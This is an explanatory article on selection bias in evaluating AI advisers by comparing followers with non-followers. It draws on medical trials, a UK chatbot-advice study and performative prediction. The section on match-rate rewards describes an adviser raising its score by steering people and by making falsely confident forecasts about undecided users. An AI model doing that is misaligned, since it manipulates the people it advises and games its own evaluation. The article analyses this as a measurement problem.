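# Selection bias when comparing people who follow AI advice with people who ignore it

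## Why accurate advice among followers has three possible explanations

AI systems advise people on which course to take, how to invest a pension and what dose of a drug to give, and people can usually ignore the advice. An easy way to test such a system is to compare the outcomes of people who followed its advice with the outcomes of people who didn't. This comparison is misleading when the two groups would have had different outcomes anyway. Statisticians call this selection bias, and it is an old problem in studies of smoking, job training and school meals, which people partly choose for themselves.

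Suppose a careers app recommends either care work or bookkeeping to each user, along with a short course that leads to that field. A year later, 75% of the users who enrolled on the recommended course work in the recommended field, compared with about 37% of those who did not enrol. The app's recommendations look accurate, at least for the users who followed them.

The app is an *adviser*, meaning an AI system that recommends an action or predicts an outcome to a person who is free to ignore it. *Following* means doing what the adviser recommended, for whatever reason, which here means enrolling on the course. A *match* is an outcome that agrees with what the adviser recommended or predicted, and the *match rate* is the share of cases that match. Following and matching can each happen without the other, since some people enrol and then drop out, while others enter the field without ever enrolling.

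Followers may have a high match rate because the app predicted where they were going. *Foresight* is the part of the match rate that exceeds what an uninformed recommendation would score and would remain if the advice affected nobody. The match rate may also be high because the advice changed where people went. *Influence* is the change in the outcome caused by the advice or by following it. An adviser that raises its match rate by changing people's outcomes is a *steering adviser*, whether or not anyone designed it to be one.

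The remaining possibility is that the followers were heading for the recommended field already. Someone who has spent two years looking after a grandparent hears "care work" and signs up; had the app said "bookkeeping", she would have closed it. *Selection bias* is the difference in outcomes that followers and non-followers would show even if nobody followed the advice. (The phrase has another common meaning, a sample that does not represent its population, as Scott Cunningham notes in the textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*.)

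### Following, agreeing and merely seeing

People can follow a recommendation only if they receive it, a condition the medical literature has overlooked more than once. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a system that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's decisions. But the system learned from intensive-care records of 2001 to 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, and the comparison also used past records, so the doctors had no suggestions to follow. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, nonetheless reported lower mortality "when prescribers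 followed the AI Clinician's suggestions".

The survey *Glucocorticoid therapy for sepsis in the AI era* makes the same mistake about steroids. It discusses *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, in which Bologheanu and colleagues (2023) ran an algorithm on the past records of sepsis patients in Amsterdam. The survey reports that 22.38% of patients died in intensive care where the doctor's decision agreed with the algorithm's, and 28.33% where it did not. It credits the difference to "adherence to the algorithm's guidance", but the doctors had made their decisions before the algorithm was run on the records, so they could not have been following it. Bologheanu and colleagues said the algorithm still needed outside validation before anyone evaluated it at the bedside.

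In cases like these, the advice cannot have influenced any patient, but patients who happened to get the better dose may have lived because of it. Doctors and algorithms may also agree most readily about the patients who are easiest to treat. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the tube feeding of intensive-care patients between 2008 and 2019 with the doses their own system would have chosen. Deaths were again lowest where the two were close, but the paper acknowledges that those patients may have been less ill. It also warns of "selection-on-agreement bias" in evaluations limited to cases where doctor and system agree.

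Agreement can mislead even when people do see the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI and distinguished two common measures. The agreement fraction is how often a person's decision matches the advice, and the switch fraction is how often a person changes an initial decision after seeing it. Only the switch fraction requires a record of the initial decision, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected. Outside the laboratory, there may be no initial decision to record, because people often consult the AI before they have formed any view, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out. For some of its datasets, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead uses a comparison group that received no advice. The share of that group who disagree with the AI estimates how much the advice could change decisions, and the difference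 between the two groups' decisions estimates how much it did.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) shows how much prior agreement can matter. In this experiment, 400 participants chose pension portfolios, and those who ended up near the recommendation had mostly started near it. For each extra unit of distance between a participant's initial portfolio and the recommendation, the final portfolio was 0.925 units further away.

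The definition of following used for the careers app deliberately excludes motive, because enrolment records don't include it. The followers therefore include people who would have enrolled anyway, so it always matters which measure a study used.

Seeing advice can also change decisions in ways that a record of who followed it would miss. In the sepsis experiment *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of the AI named treatment plans to avoid instead of a plan to adopt. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of participants choosing the plans it warned against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Because this version didn't recommend a treatment, counting who adopted the AI's recommendation would not capture this change.

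### Potential outcomes and the raw gap

Separating influence from selection takes some notation. Let F = 1 for a person who follows and F = 0 for a person who does not, and let Y = 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each person has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), the outcome if that person follows, and Y(0), the outcome if the same person does not. The effect of following on one person is Y(1) − Y(0). The outcome that actually occurs is

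Y = F · Y(1) + (1 − F) · Y(0)

so for a follower we see Y(1) and never Y(0), and for a non-follower the reverse. More data does not help, because the missing outcome never happened. As *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* puts it, a dataset of any size is "too small by half".

Averages are more tractable. Write E[Y | F = 1] for the average outcome among followers, which for matches is just their match rate. The raw gap between followers and non-followers is

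E[Y | F = 1] − E[Y | F = 0] = E[Y(1) | F = 1] − E[Y(0) | F = 0]

Now subtract and add back the match rate that the followers would have had without following, E[Y(0) | F = 1]:

raw gap = {E[Y(1) | F = 1] − E[Y(0) | F = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | F = 1] − E[Y(0) | F = 0]}

The first bracketed term compares followers' outcomes with the outcomes they would have had without following the advice, which gives the average effect of following on those who followed. The second is the selection bias, the difference there would be between followers and non-followers if neither group followed the advice. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets this out and calls the raw gap the "prima facie" effect. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) credits the same identity to Angrist and Pischke's 2009 book. The identity holds for any data because it is derived only by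 adding and subtracting the same number.

Either bracketed term can be zero while the raw gap is large. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which smoking marijuana has no effect on how long people live. If the people who choose to smoke differ in other ways that shorten life, the raw comparison still makes smoking look harmful.

The two brackets can also have opposite signs. Cunningham gives an example of ten invented COVID patients, five of them on ventilators. The ventilated patients live 0.4 years less on average than the others, even though ventilators add 4.4 years to their lives. They were so much sicker that without ventilators they would have lived 4.8 years less than the patients who never needed one, and 4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4. Helpful advice could look useless or harmful for the same reason if most of the people who followed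 it were already in trouble.

### A worked example

Suppose the careers app has 1,000 users in three groups. Two hundred are *always-followers*, who enrol on whatever course the app recommends. Four hundred are *compliers*, who enrol only if they also get encouragement, such as a reminder message. The other 400 are *never-followers*. The app sends the reminder to half of each group, chosen by lottery. Assume for now that getting the reminder or seeing a recommendation affects a person's career only through enrolment, so Y(0) is also the outcome that person would have had without the app.

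| Kind of user | Number | Match rate if they follow | Match rate if they do not | Number who follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-followers | 200 | 90% | 80% | 200 |
| Compliers | 400 | 60% | 50% | 200 |
| Never-followers | 400 | never observed | 30% | 0 |

The 400 followers are the 200 always-followers and the 200 compliers who got the reminder. They had 180 + 120 = 300 matches, a rate of 75%. The 600 non-followers are the other 200 compliers and the 400 never-followers. They had 100 + 120 = 220 matches, a rate of 36.7%. These are the rates the careers app started with, and the raw gap is 38.3 points.

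If the 400 followers had not followed the advice, they would have produced 160 + 100 = 260 matches, or 65%. Following it therefore raised their match rate by 10 points, from 65% to 75%. The other 28.3 points of the gap between followers and everybody else, from 36.7% to 65%, are selection bias, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the app's apparent success with its followers.

An analyst with the app's records would have the 75% and the 36.7%, but not the 65%, because it describes something that did not happen. The records also don't show which kind of user each person is.

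### Why 50% without following is not yet foresight

Half the compliers would end up in the recommended field even if they never took the course, but an app with no information about its users could achieve the same match rate. Suppose that, left alone, half of all users would go into care work and half into bookkeeping. An app that chose each recommendation by coin toss would be right 50% of the time, as would an app that recommended care work to everyone. The compliers' 50% match rate without following would therefore not be evidence that the app predicted their choices.

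Across all 1,000 users, the match rate if nobody followed would be 48% (160 + 200 + 120 matches). That is two points below the coin, so this app has no foresight. Its 75% among followers breaks down as 50 points that a coin would get, minus 2 for the app's slightly worse guesses, plus 17 because the followers were readier than the average user to end up where the app pointed, plus 10 for the effect of following. (The 17 is smaller than the selection bias of 28.3 because it compares followers with all users, themselves included.)

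The always-followers match 80% of the time even without following, but this doesn't show that the app knew them, because people sort themselves after hearing the advice. Suppose the recommendations came from a coin flip. Someone already set on care work would be likely to enrol if the coin picked "care work" and to ignore it if the coin picked "bookkeeping". The recommendations would then tend to suit the people who enrolled, even though they were random. The never-followers match only 30% of the time because many of them ignored the app when it was wrong about them. The baseline therefore has to cover everyone who got a recommendation, rather than a subgroup selected by its response to the advice.

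The baseline also depends on how common the outcomes are. If 70% of users were going into care work anyway, recommending care work to everyone would match 70% of them, and an app with a 65% match rate would do worse than one that used no information about individuals. Tan and colleagues included a kind of uninformed baseline, a policy that picks feeding doses at random, and found that deaths were associated with distance from their own system's doses but not with distance from the random ones. That check is useful but fairly easy to pass. Their training method keeps the system close to doses that doctors gave, so a patient whose doses were far from its recommendations was probably also treated unusually, possibly for a medical reason.

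Even a score well above the baseline shows foresight only if the advice did not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a target "forecast-invariant" when its probabilities do not depend on the forecast. Most of what people ask advisers about is not forecast-invariant. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them, and that such predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that an adviser knew anything about what would have happened without the advice.

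### What a reward for matches pays for

The distinction matters mainly because match rates are a natural thing to optimise. An adviser whose training or commercial success depends on them is rewarded equally whatever produces the matches.

Research on *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change what they predict, has worked out part of this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of a model θ on data D. If D(φ) is the data under the model now in use, φ, and D(θ) is the data that results from deploying θ, the error of θ after deployment is

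Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + {Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))}

The term outside the brackets is the error on the world as it stands, and reducing it is called *learning*. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by the model changing the world, and pushing it below zero is called *steering*. *Performative Power* (2022) makes the same split and observes that a firm can steer a population towards more predictable behaviour. If the starting point is a world without the careers app, the error is 52%, and deployment lowers it to 48%. The whole improvement comes from steering, which lowered the error by 10 points among the 400 users who followed the advice.

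*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) illustrates the incentive with a simple model. If an event has probability p and an expert forecasts q, the probability becomes αq + (1 − α)p, where α measures how strongly the forecast influences the event. With p at 50% and α at 0.2, an honest forecast of 50% changes nothing. A forecast of 100% raises the probability to 60%, and following the advice has the same kind of effect for compliers. An adviser rewarded for predictions that match outcomes therefore does better by making a falsely confident forecast about an undecided person than by admitting that the person is undecided.

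The learning and steering formula has no separate term for selection because it scores a model on everyone. Selection affects the score when it covers only the people who followed the advice, which can easily happen because they may be the only ones who report how things went. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related worst case, in which an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population negates them.

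This kind of score can rise when an adviser loses followers. Suppose the careers app became so off-putting that compliers would not enrol even when reminded, and only the 200 always-followers took its courses. Its match rate among followers would rise from 75% to 90%, while the number of matches among all 1,000 users would fall from 520 to 500.

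## How people who follow advice differ from people who do not

In the careers app example, followers were about 28 percentage points more likely than other users to reach the recommended field even without the course, but this gap results from the numbers chosen for the example. Among real users, such a gap comes from traits that affect both whether people follow the advice and how they would have fared without it. A trait that affects only one of these does not bias the comparison. For example, the day of the week would not matter if people who open the app on a Tuesday enrol more often but are no better or worse at finding work.

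### Traits that make advice look better or worse than it is

Some traits make people both more likely to take a recommended bookkeeping course and more likely to find a job, which makes the advice look better than it is. A user who badly wants a new career is more likely to enrol, and would have sent off more applications even without the course. Good health makes it easier to finish a course and to hold down a job. Someone who is good with numbers finds a bookkeeping course less daunting and is also a better candidate for a bookkeeping job. People with more spare time can more easily attend classes and look for work. A person who readily takes suggestions from an app may also take them from relatives and former colleagues, who sometimes know of vacancies.

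Need tends to make advice look less effective than it is. Someone who has been out of work for years may sign up for any course an app recommends and still have poor prospects. Low skill can have the same effect if people who struggle to weigh their options rely on the app while more capable users ignore it and do well anyway.

Suppose instead that the 200 always-followers are long-term unemployed people who would reach the recommended field 10% of the time without the course and 20% of the time with it. If everything else stays the same, the 400 followers have 40 + 120 = 160 matches, a rate of 40%, compared with 36.7% for the non-followers. Following the advice still raises the match rate by 10 points, but the raw gap is only 3.3 points because the followers would have matched 30% of the time without following it, 6.7 points below the non-followers. An analyst with only the raw figures would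 conclude that the course has little effect.

People who follow advice often differ from those who do not in some ways that should improve their outcomes and others that should worsen them. *Adherence to cardioprotective medications and mortality among patients with diabetes* compares patients who kept taking their heart medicines with patients who did not. The first group had less heart failure (34.4% against 41.6%) and less kidney disease (14.1% against 19.0%), which should have helped them survive, but they were also about two years older, which should have raised their risk of death. During the study, 6.7% of the first group died, compared with 12.1% of the second. No one could have predicted the direction of the overall bias from a list of traits.

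### Advice about problems and advice about hobbies

Similar differences may explain the results of a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a subject and answered some questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with the chatbot GPT-4o. In eight versions, participants discussed a problem in their chosen area. These versions differed in whether the researchers told the model to stress safety, told it to suggest concrete actions, or gave it the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about their hobbies or interests.

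About 95% of the participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, so this measure of following is self-reported. The researchers also measured well-being before the conversation, right after it and at the later session, and combined many questionnaires into a single score.

| | Advised on a personal problem | Talked about hobbies |
|---|---|---|
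| Said they followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Followers' extra gain in well-being, straight after the conversation | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Followers' extra gain in well-being, two to three weeks later | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Each gain in the table is the difference between followers and non-followers in the same column. People who followed advice about their hobbies gained at least as much over non-followers as people who followed personal advice did, so the first column alone is weak evidence that following an AI's personal advice makes people feel better. If the content of the personal advice had produced the improvement, we would expect a larger gap among the people who received it. The hobby group was small, and the 95% interval around its gain of 0.17 runs from 0.06 to 0.28, so the trial does not show that its gap was actually larger.

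In the comparison between randomised groups, by contrast, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower straight after the conversation than people who had discussed hobbies. By the later session the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

A larger version of the trial, from August 2026, had 6,474 participants and added two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. The Japanese technology columnist 山下 (2026) reports in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* that between 74.6% and 79.3% of the people advised on personal problems said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group. Followers in both groups again gained well-being, but the randomised groups again ended with similar well-being.

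### What the follower gap could mean

The timing of the gains in the first version is another reason to suspect selection. People who would later report following the advice had already gained more than the others by the end of the conversation, before they could have changed jobs, seen a doctor or repaired a friendship. Nearly half of the eventual gap had appeared by then among people with personal problems, and about three quarters in the hobby group. Acting on the advice cannot have caused this early difference. It could reflect a lasting trait, such as optimism, or a conversation that went well and left the participant more cheerful and more willing to act.

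Luettgau and colleagues leave several explanations open. Participants who were ready to change their lives may have been both more inclined to follow advice and more likely to improve without it. People who tend to report following advice may also tend to report feeling better, perhaps because they think the researchers expect it. Both would be selection, although in the second case the participants may have followed less advice than they reported.

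Following an AI's suggestions may also do people good whatever the subject. The hobby conversations did contain advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Joining a running club at the chatbot's suggestion, for example, may well have made someone feel better.

The randomised comparison doesn't show whether following the advice helped the people who followed it. Assume first that following caused all of both later gaps between followers and non-followers, and that the conversations had no other lasting effect. Following would then have raised average well-being by 0.756 × 0.11 = 0.083 in the group with personal problems and by 0.595 × 0.17 = 0.101 in the hobby group, leaving the first group about 0.02 behind the second. If following had no effect either, the groups would have ended up level. The measured difference is consistent with both possibilities. The trial is good evidence that one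 conversation about a problem does no more for well-being after a few weeks than one about hobbies.

The researchers found that religious believers, younger people and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. If believers, for example, also recover faster from a difficult period for other reasons, part of the difference in outcomes between followers and non-followers would not be due to the advice. Participants followed advice most often when their problem was moderately severe and least often when they called it very severe, though 62% of those with very severe problems still said they had followed it. Following also varied by subject, from 73.0% after discussions of health to 64.8% after discussions of careers.

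These are correlations, as noted in the paper, and participants also influenced the advice they received by how they talked to the chatbot. But the lottery determined who got a chatbot with access to their personal details, and that access raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Asking followers whether the advice had helped would not have avoided selection bias. Participants rated how much better the advice had made them feel on a five-point scale, and followers gave ratings about one point higher than non-followers for both personal advice (1.00) and hobby advice (0.98).

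### Patients who took their placebo

A placebo makes a better comparison than a chat about hobbies when the outcome is death, because nobody expects an inactive pill to keep people alive. The best-known case is the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that tested five drugs against a placebo. Between 1966 and 1969, it enrolled men who had already had a heart attack. One of the drugs, clofibrate, was meant to lower the fats in the blood. It made little difference to the death rate, with 20.0% of the clofibrate group dying within five years, compared with 20.9% of the placebo group.

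About a third of the men in each of these groups took less than 80% of their capsules, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*. Clofibrate might have worked for the men who took it properly, so in 1980 the trial's investigators compared men who took at least 80% of their capsules with men who took fewer. At each visit, clinic staff had estimated how many capsules each man took by questioning him, counting his leftover capsules, or both. The comparison made clofibrate look effective, but the same comparison in the placebo group showed a similar difference.

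*Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2016) reprints the 1980 figures. Curt Furberg's commentary in the James Lind Library, *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, gives similar figures from a later trial of aspirin in heart patients, which reported deaths separately for patients with good and poor adherence.

| Trial and group | Deaths among good adherers | Deaths among poor adherers | Gap in points |
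|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary Drug Project, clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 9.6 |
| Coronary Drug Project, placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 13.1 |
| Aspirin trial, aspirin | 6.1% | 21.9% | 15.8 |
| Aspirin trial, placebo | 5.1% | 22.0% | 16.9 |

People who take their pills faithfully tend to do better for reasons unrelated to the pills, which medical researchers call the *healthy-adherer effect*. Some of those reasons probably concern how people live in general. For example, a cautious person may take pills on time and also drive carefully. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* discusses a group of women who were all taking a placebo. Those who took less than 80% of it had twice the rate of hip fractures and 1.67 times the rate of death from cancer. The same paper mentions a study in which people who took more of their placebo also had better outcomes for road and workplace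 accidents.

In the Coronary Drug Project, though, much of the effect seems to have come from men who stopped taking their pills because they were getting worse. To join, every man had to take at least 80% of a placebo during a two-month trial run, so the participants were unusually reliable at the start. The 1980 investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at that point, including smoking and blood pressure, and a gap of 9.4 points remained in the placebo group. Thirty-five years later, Murray and Hernán reanalyzed the data and also adjusted for changes during the trial, such as heart failure, angina and changes in other medication. This reduced the gap to 2.5 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 7.0.

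Murray and Hernán also found a flaw in how the original analysis measured adherence. It counted a missed clinic visit as four months without pills, but men who had missed their last visit were dying at 1.8 times the rate of those who had attended. The analysis therefore counted some men as poor adherers because they were too ill to come in. When Murray and Hernán counted missed visits as the original analysis had, 7.6 points of the gap remained after their fuller adjustment.

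A second reanalysis, *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018), also accounted for when each man died. Its estimates of the remaining gap ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 percentage points, each with a wide confidence interval.

The same thing could happen with an AI adviser whose advice people have to follow over a long period. For example, a health-coaching app might recommend a daily walk and count anyone who stops logging walks as a non-follower. Users who develop a bad hip would stop walking, so non-followers would have worse mobility in the app's records. Measuring whether people enrol on a recommended course is less prone to this problem because enrolment happens once, near the start, but measuring whether they finish the course would have the same problem.

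### Employees who joined a wellness programme

Employers want to know whether workplace wellness programmes, which offer things like health checks and exercise classes, save money. *Impacts of chronic disease prevention programs implemented by private health insurers* reviews nine studies of insurer-run wellness programmes and rates eight of them at high risk of bias. One of those eight estimated that the HealthPass programme returned $2.83 for every dollar spent in 2002, and between $1.16 and $1.58 in each of the next three years. People who had not joined made more claims for hospital stays and prescriptions. But people who are already ill may be less keen on exercise classes, and they would have made more claims with or without the programme.

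Most of the evidence on workplace wellness programmes comes from comparing participants with non-participants, as Payne, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Outcomes Associated with Participation in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study*. In the Illinois study, investigators used a lottery to assign 4,834 employees to a group that could join a wellness programme or to a control group, and surveyed them at the start and then yearly for three years. Within this workforce, comparing participants with non-participants suggested that the programme had benefits, but comparing the randomised groups did not. The employees who joined had already spent less on medical care and had healthier habits in the year before the programme began.

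### Looking for a gap where advice could do nothing

In all three cases, followers and non-followers differed in outcomes that following the advice should not have affected, or should have affected less. This suggests a general test for selection bias, which is to compare the two groups on an outcome that following the advice cannot affect. Any raw gap in that outcome is due to selection bias or chance.

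An analyst can check whether people who follow advice differ from people who don't for reasons other than the advice by comparing them under an inactive treatment, such as a placebo, or on an outcome that the advice could not plausibly change, such as road accidents. Outcomes from before the advice arrived are often the easiest to find. Before showing new users any recommendation, the careers app could ask which jobs they had applied for in the past month. If the people who later enrolled in the course had applied for jobs in the recommended field twice as often as the people who didn't, the course could not have caused that difference.

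A clear gap of this kind shows that followers and non-followers were different to begin with, but it does not show that following had no effect where it could have had one. The James Lind Library commentary describes a 2006 meta-analysis in which people who took their pills faithfully had about half the odds of dying of those who did not, whether the pills were a placebo (an odds ratio of 0.56) or a real drug (0.55). For drugs that turned out to be harmful, faithful patients had 2.9 times the odds of dying. These patients were presumably careful people too, but the harm from the drug outweighed any advantage that gave them. Someone who concluded from the placebo results that adherence was only a sign of good health would have missed this harm.

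Subtracting the placebo group's gap between faithful and unfaithful patients from the drug group's gap may not isolate the drug's effect. In the Coronary Drug Project, faithful patients had a 9.6-point survival advantage on clofibrate and a 13.1-point advantage on placebo. If the difference were the drug's effect, it would mean that clofibrate killed 3.5 of every 100 men who took it properly, even though the clofibrate group as a whole had slightly fewer deaths. Chance could easily account for a difference of that size. The subtraction also assumes that selection was equally strong in both groups, and it may not have been. Furberg points out that patients on a real drug may stop because of side effects, while patients on a placebo may stop because they notice no benefit.

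The same assumption looks doubtful for the AI Security Institute's trial. About three quarters of one group and three fifths of the other reported following the advice, so the two sets of followers probably included somewhat different kinds of people. The content of the advice can also affect who follows it. For example, the people who follow advice about a marriage are likely to differ from those who follow advice about watercolours.

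Finding no gap between the groups is weaker evidence than finding one. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* notes that some studies found no link between adherence and wrist fractures, so a researcher who had checked only wrist fractures might have thought the two groups were comparable. The check is most useful when its outcome depends on the same traits as the outcome of interest. For the careers app, past job applications would be much better than road accidents.

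The test also assumes that the inactive condition does not affect the outcome. Murray and Hernán assume that taking a placebo does not affect whether a person dies, and they warn that this would be less reasonable for pain or the severity of symptoms. Self-reported well-being is more like pain than death in this respect, and a conversation about hobbies is much less inert than a placebo pill. The gap between followers and non-followers in the hobby group is therefore a reason to suspect selection in the AI Security Institute's trial, but a poor measure of how much there was.

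## How advice shapes who appears to follow it

Whether a person counts as a follower depends partly on what the adviser recommends. For example, the woman who had looked after her grandparent would not have followed the careers app if it had recommended bookkeeping. Changing an adviser's recommendations can therefore change who its followers are, and so how well they would have done as a group without the advice.

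### Agreeing with the advice beforehand

Some people count as followers because they already planned to do what the adviser recommended. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* recorded this prior agreement directly in a pension experiment by having participants choose a portfolio before and after seeing advice. The participants, employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55, divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each then saw one of two fixed recommendations, assigned at random, and could revise their first choice. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio with 30% in one of the two riskiest products, and GPT-4o a cautious one with 40% in the two safest. Participants had some reason to choose carefully because they could earn a bonus that depended on the simulated performance of their final portfolio.

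To measure how far a portfolio was from the recommendation, the researchers took the difference in each product's share, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. The result is 0 for identical portfolios and about 1.4 for two portfolios that each put everything into a different product. On average, this distance fell from 0.52 before the advice to 0.41 after it. Combining these averages with the coefficient of 0.925 gives a rough formula:

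final distance ≈ 0.41 + 0.925 × (initial distance − 0.52)

By this formula, a participant who started at 0.30 would finish at about 0.21, and one who started at 0.80 would finish at about 0.67. The second participant moved further towards the recommendation (0.13 against 0.09). But if an analyst counted everyone who finished within 0.30 of the recommendation as a follower, only the first would qualify.

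The coefficient would equal exactly 1 if everyone had moved closer to the recommendation by the same amount, so a value close to 1 does not mean that people ignored the advice. 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, on average making about half of the change it suggested. They also made changes unrelated to the recommendation, so the average distance fell by only about a fifth.

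The random assignment shows that the advice had a substantial effect on people's choices. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%.

Prior agreement would still distort a comparison of outcomes. Being assigned the aggressive recommendation raised the final portfolio's expected annual return by 1.2 percentage points and also raised its risk. Comparing participants who finished near that recommendation with those who finished far from it would mix the effect of being assigned it with the first group's existing taste for risk.

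In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) studied Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" links, where following a recommendation means clicking on it. They had no record of what people planned before seeing a recommendation, but estimated it indirectly. In their example, a shopper comes to Amazon for winter gloves, sees a winter hat beside them and clicks. Someone buying gloves may well want a hat too, and would have searched for one without the link.

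"Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data" used the browsing records of 2.1 million people over nine months in 2013 and 2014 to find products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level. It kept the cases in which direct traffic to the products recommended alongside them stayed roughly steady. The extra visitors had presumably not come for the recommended products, so if they clicked through to one, the link probably caused the visit. There were about three such clicks for every 100 extra visitors. Applied to ordinary days, that rate accounted for only about a quarter of the clicks on recommendation links. At least three quarters of the visits through those links would probably have happened anyway.

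The figure applies to popular products, many of them e-books, and to one kind of link, so it may not hold for the rest of Amazon. But *Split-door criterion* later examined a large, representative sample of the products people viewed there and again found that click-through rates overstate what the recommendations cause. This is unsurprising because links based on what people tend to buy together often point to something the shopper already wants, though they can still save the shopper a search.

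### When a recommendation changes who takes it up

Advice can also attract a different kind of person to a behaviour. *Health Recommendations and Selection in Health Behaviors* (Oster, 2019) illustrates this with an invented example. Suppose pineapple does nothing for the heart, but one study finds by chance that it prevents heart attacks. The people who then eat more pineapple will tend to be those who worry most about their health and already exercise and avoid smoking. The next study will therefore find a stronger link between pineapple and healthy hearts, which will seem to confirm the first.

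Vitamin E is a real example because the advice about it changed twice. In 1993 two prominent studies reported that it prevented heart disease, and many more people began taking it. In 2004 an analysis that pooled randomised trials suggested that high doses might increase the risk of death, and use fell. Before 1993, people who took vitamin E were 0.7 percentage points less likely to smoke than people who did not. The gap grew to 4 points while vitamin E was in favour, then shrank to 1.6 points. The links between taking vitamin E and education, income, exercise and diet also strengthened while it was in favour.

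The apparent benefits of vitamin E rose and fell in the same way. Oster compared the death rates of nurses who did and did not take it, using the Nurses' Health Study, which has surveyed a group of American nurses every two years since 1976. For diet, Oster used a national health survey and looked at body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Over the years covered, official advice turned against sugar and saturated fat, while studies increasingly favoured the Mediterranean diet.

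| Behaviour | Outcome | Early period | Middle period | Late period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking vitamin E | Risk of death within two years | 10% lower (1984–1992) | 25% to 30% lower (1993–2003) | 10% lower (2004–2010) |
| Getting 10 points more of one's carbohydrates from sugar | BMI | 0.02 lower (before 2000) | 0.01 lower (2000–2012) | 0.26 higher (after 2012) |
| Getting 10 points more of one's fat from saturated fat | BMI | 0.14 lower (before 1990) | 0.06 lower (1990–2005) | 0.24 higher (after 2005) |
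| Scoring one point more for a Mediterranean diet | BMI | 0.21 lower (before 2005) | 0.24 lower (2005–2010) | 0.52 lower (after 2010) |

These figures take account of age and, for the diets, sex. (Oster's paper gives both 25% and 30% for vitamin E in the middle period.) In the early period, people with more education and higher incomes got slightly more of their carbohydrates from sugar than other people, but by the late period they got less.

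Oster found similar changes in who took vitamin D, which came into favour around 2007 and met more scepticism from about 2012. The gap in use between more and less educated people doubled from the late 1990s to the late 2000s. Oster's vitamin D data were not linked to health outcomes, so this example shows only the change in selection.

The argument assumes that each behaviour has the same effect on everyone. If the people who started taking vitamin E after 1993 benefited more than those who were already taking it, the link with survival would have strengthened even without any change in selection. Oster cannot rule this out but considers selection more likely. For vitamin E, that seems right, because the gap in smoking grew and shrank along with the apparent benefit, and the pooled trials showed no benefit that could explain a 25% lower death rate.

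Behaviours that have no effect are especially prone to this problem. About one in twenty studies of a useless behaviour will find an effect by chance at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the finding is favourable and people act on it, selection can make the link keep appearing in later studies until someone runs a randomised trial.

An AI adviser that learns from its own users' outcomes could produce the same cycle without any published studies. Suppose the careers app starts recommending an evening course that makes no difference to anyone's prospects. If ambitious users are the most likely to follow the recommendation, the app's records will soon show that people who take the course do well. An app trained on those records would then recommend the course more strongly. Measuring the selection bias before the app began recommending the course would not help much, because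 the recommendation would change the bias.

### Following in easy cases and overriding in hard ones

The same person may follow an adviser in some cases and override it in others. Suppose a manager fills 100 jobs with the help of a hiring test, 70 on the day shift and 30 on the night shift. Whoever is hired, 80% of day workers and 40% of night workers are still there six months later. The manager follows the test for 60 of the day jobs but only 5 of the night jobs, which are hard to fill and seem to call for personal judgement.

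Of the 65 people hired on the test's recommendation, 48 + 2 = 50 stay, or 77%. Of the 35 hired against it, 8 + 10 = 18 stay, or 51%. The test appears to raise retention by about 25 points, although in this example it has no effect. Stable differences between managers cannot explain the gap because there is only one manager.

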